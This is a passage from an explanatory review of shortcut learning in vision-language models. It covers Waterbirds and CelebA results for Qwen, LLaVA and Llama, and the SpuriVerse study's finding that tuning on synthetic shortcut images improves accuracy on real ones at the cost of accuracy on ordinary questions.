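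Hosseini and colleagues doubt that Waterbirds is a suitable test for models like Qwen2-VL. The dataset was designed to corrupt training, but these models never train on it, so any shortcut they show must come from elsewhere. The pasted pictures also look unlike ordinary photographs, and a model may fail on them for that reason alone. Hosseini and colleagues question CelebA for a different reason. Qwen2-VL recognised blond hair in 96.6% of blond men, compared with 41.1% under ordinary training, and many of its remaining disagreements with the labels involve pictures where the hair colour is unclear even to people.

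They still tested each model on Waterbirds, asking whether the picture shows a waterbird and listing the species that count. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Model | Waterbird, on water | Waterbird, on land | Landbird, on water | Landbird, on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 29.1% |

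A water background made every model more likely to answer yes, for both kinds of bird, by 13 to 46 points. The planted test therefore detects a real tendency to use the background, in models that no one trained on planted data. But the size of a model's gap on Waterbirds does not reliably indicate the size of its gap on COCO. LLaVA's gap for waterbirds is more than three times Qwen's on Waterbirds, while their recognition gaps on COCO are almost the same.

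### Tuning on synthetic images and testing on real ones

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test of whether synthetic images help with real shortcuts in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They began with real mistakes instead of choosing a shortcut in advance. They gave GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to shortcuts, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, a picture of a person under an umbrella in sunshine can lead a model to say that it is raining.

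For each remaining question, they generated ten pictures with the suspected shortcut and ten without it, and kept the question if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the shortcut. That left 124 shortcuts, each with one real picture and ten synthetic ones. The last filter is lenient, since about a third of questions would pass even if the shortcut had no effect and each model got half of the pictures right at random. Even so, the 124 make up only 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share could be higher, because only shortcuts that were easy to name and draw could pass, but most of the errors had some other cause or no identifiable one.

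The shortcuts also differ in kind from the usual planted ones. In the largest group, 37.1%, the model wrongly attends to the most eye-catching thing in the picture, and another 33.1% involve objects that often appear together. Misleading backgrounds, the type that Waterbirds plants, are one of four categories that make up the remaining 30%.

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models, and all scored lower on the real pictures than the 40.7% expected from guessing. This is partly because the questions were chosen from those GPT-4o got wrong, and other models often make the same mistakes. Scores on the synthetic pictures did predict which models would do better on the real ones. Across the 14 models other than GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the two is 0.71, compared with 0.25 between scores on the real shortcut questions and on ordinary ones. Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the link,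 since the partial correlation controlling for it is about 0.82. The sample is small, at 14 models and 124 questions, but the result suggests that synthetic images predict well when they copy a shortcut that someone has already found in real data.

They then fine-tuned two models on about 70% of the shortcuts and tested them on real pictures with shortcuts the models had not seen. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same benchmarks.

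| Fine-tuned on | Llama: unseen shortcuts | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen: unseen shortcuts | Qwen: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Real shortcut pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic shortcut pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic shortcut pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

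Synthetic pictures roughly doubled accuracy on real photographs with unseen shortcuts. Mitigation methods have usually transferred less well from artificial to natural images. The synthetic pictures outnumbered the real ones ten to one, so the difference between those two rows may reflect quantity.

Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. The results would fit equally well if the models had learned to distrust obvious cues. That would help on the shortcut questions, where the obvious cue always points to a wrong answer, but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Both models lost 14 to 17 points on the ordinary questions.

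Whether synthetic tuning helps overall depends on how common misleading shortcuts are. Llama gained 38.4 points on shortcut questions and lost 16.6 on ordinary ones, so the tuning raises its overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of questions contain a misleading shortcut. For Qwen the threshold is about 25%, and adding ordinary questions to the training mix lowers the thresholds to about 23% for Llama and 19% for Qwen. In the benchmarks that supplied the questions, the 124 confirmed shortcuts make up 0.2% of all questions, and the 1,717 that GPT-4o first flagged make up 3%. Tuning Qwen on the real shortcut pictures did not lower its accuracy on ordinary questions and raised its accuracy on unseen shortcuts by 10 points, but each test set has only about 25 shortcuts, so the gain amounts to two or three more correct answers.
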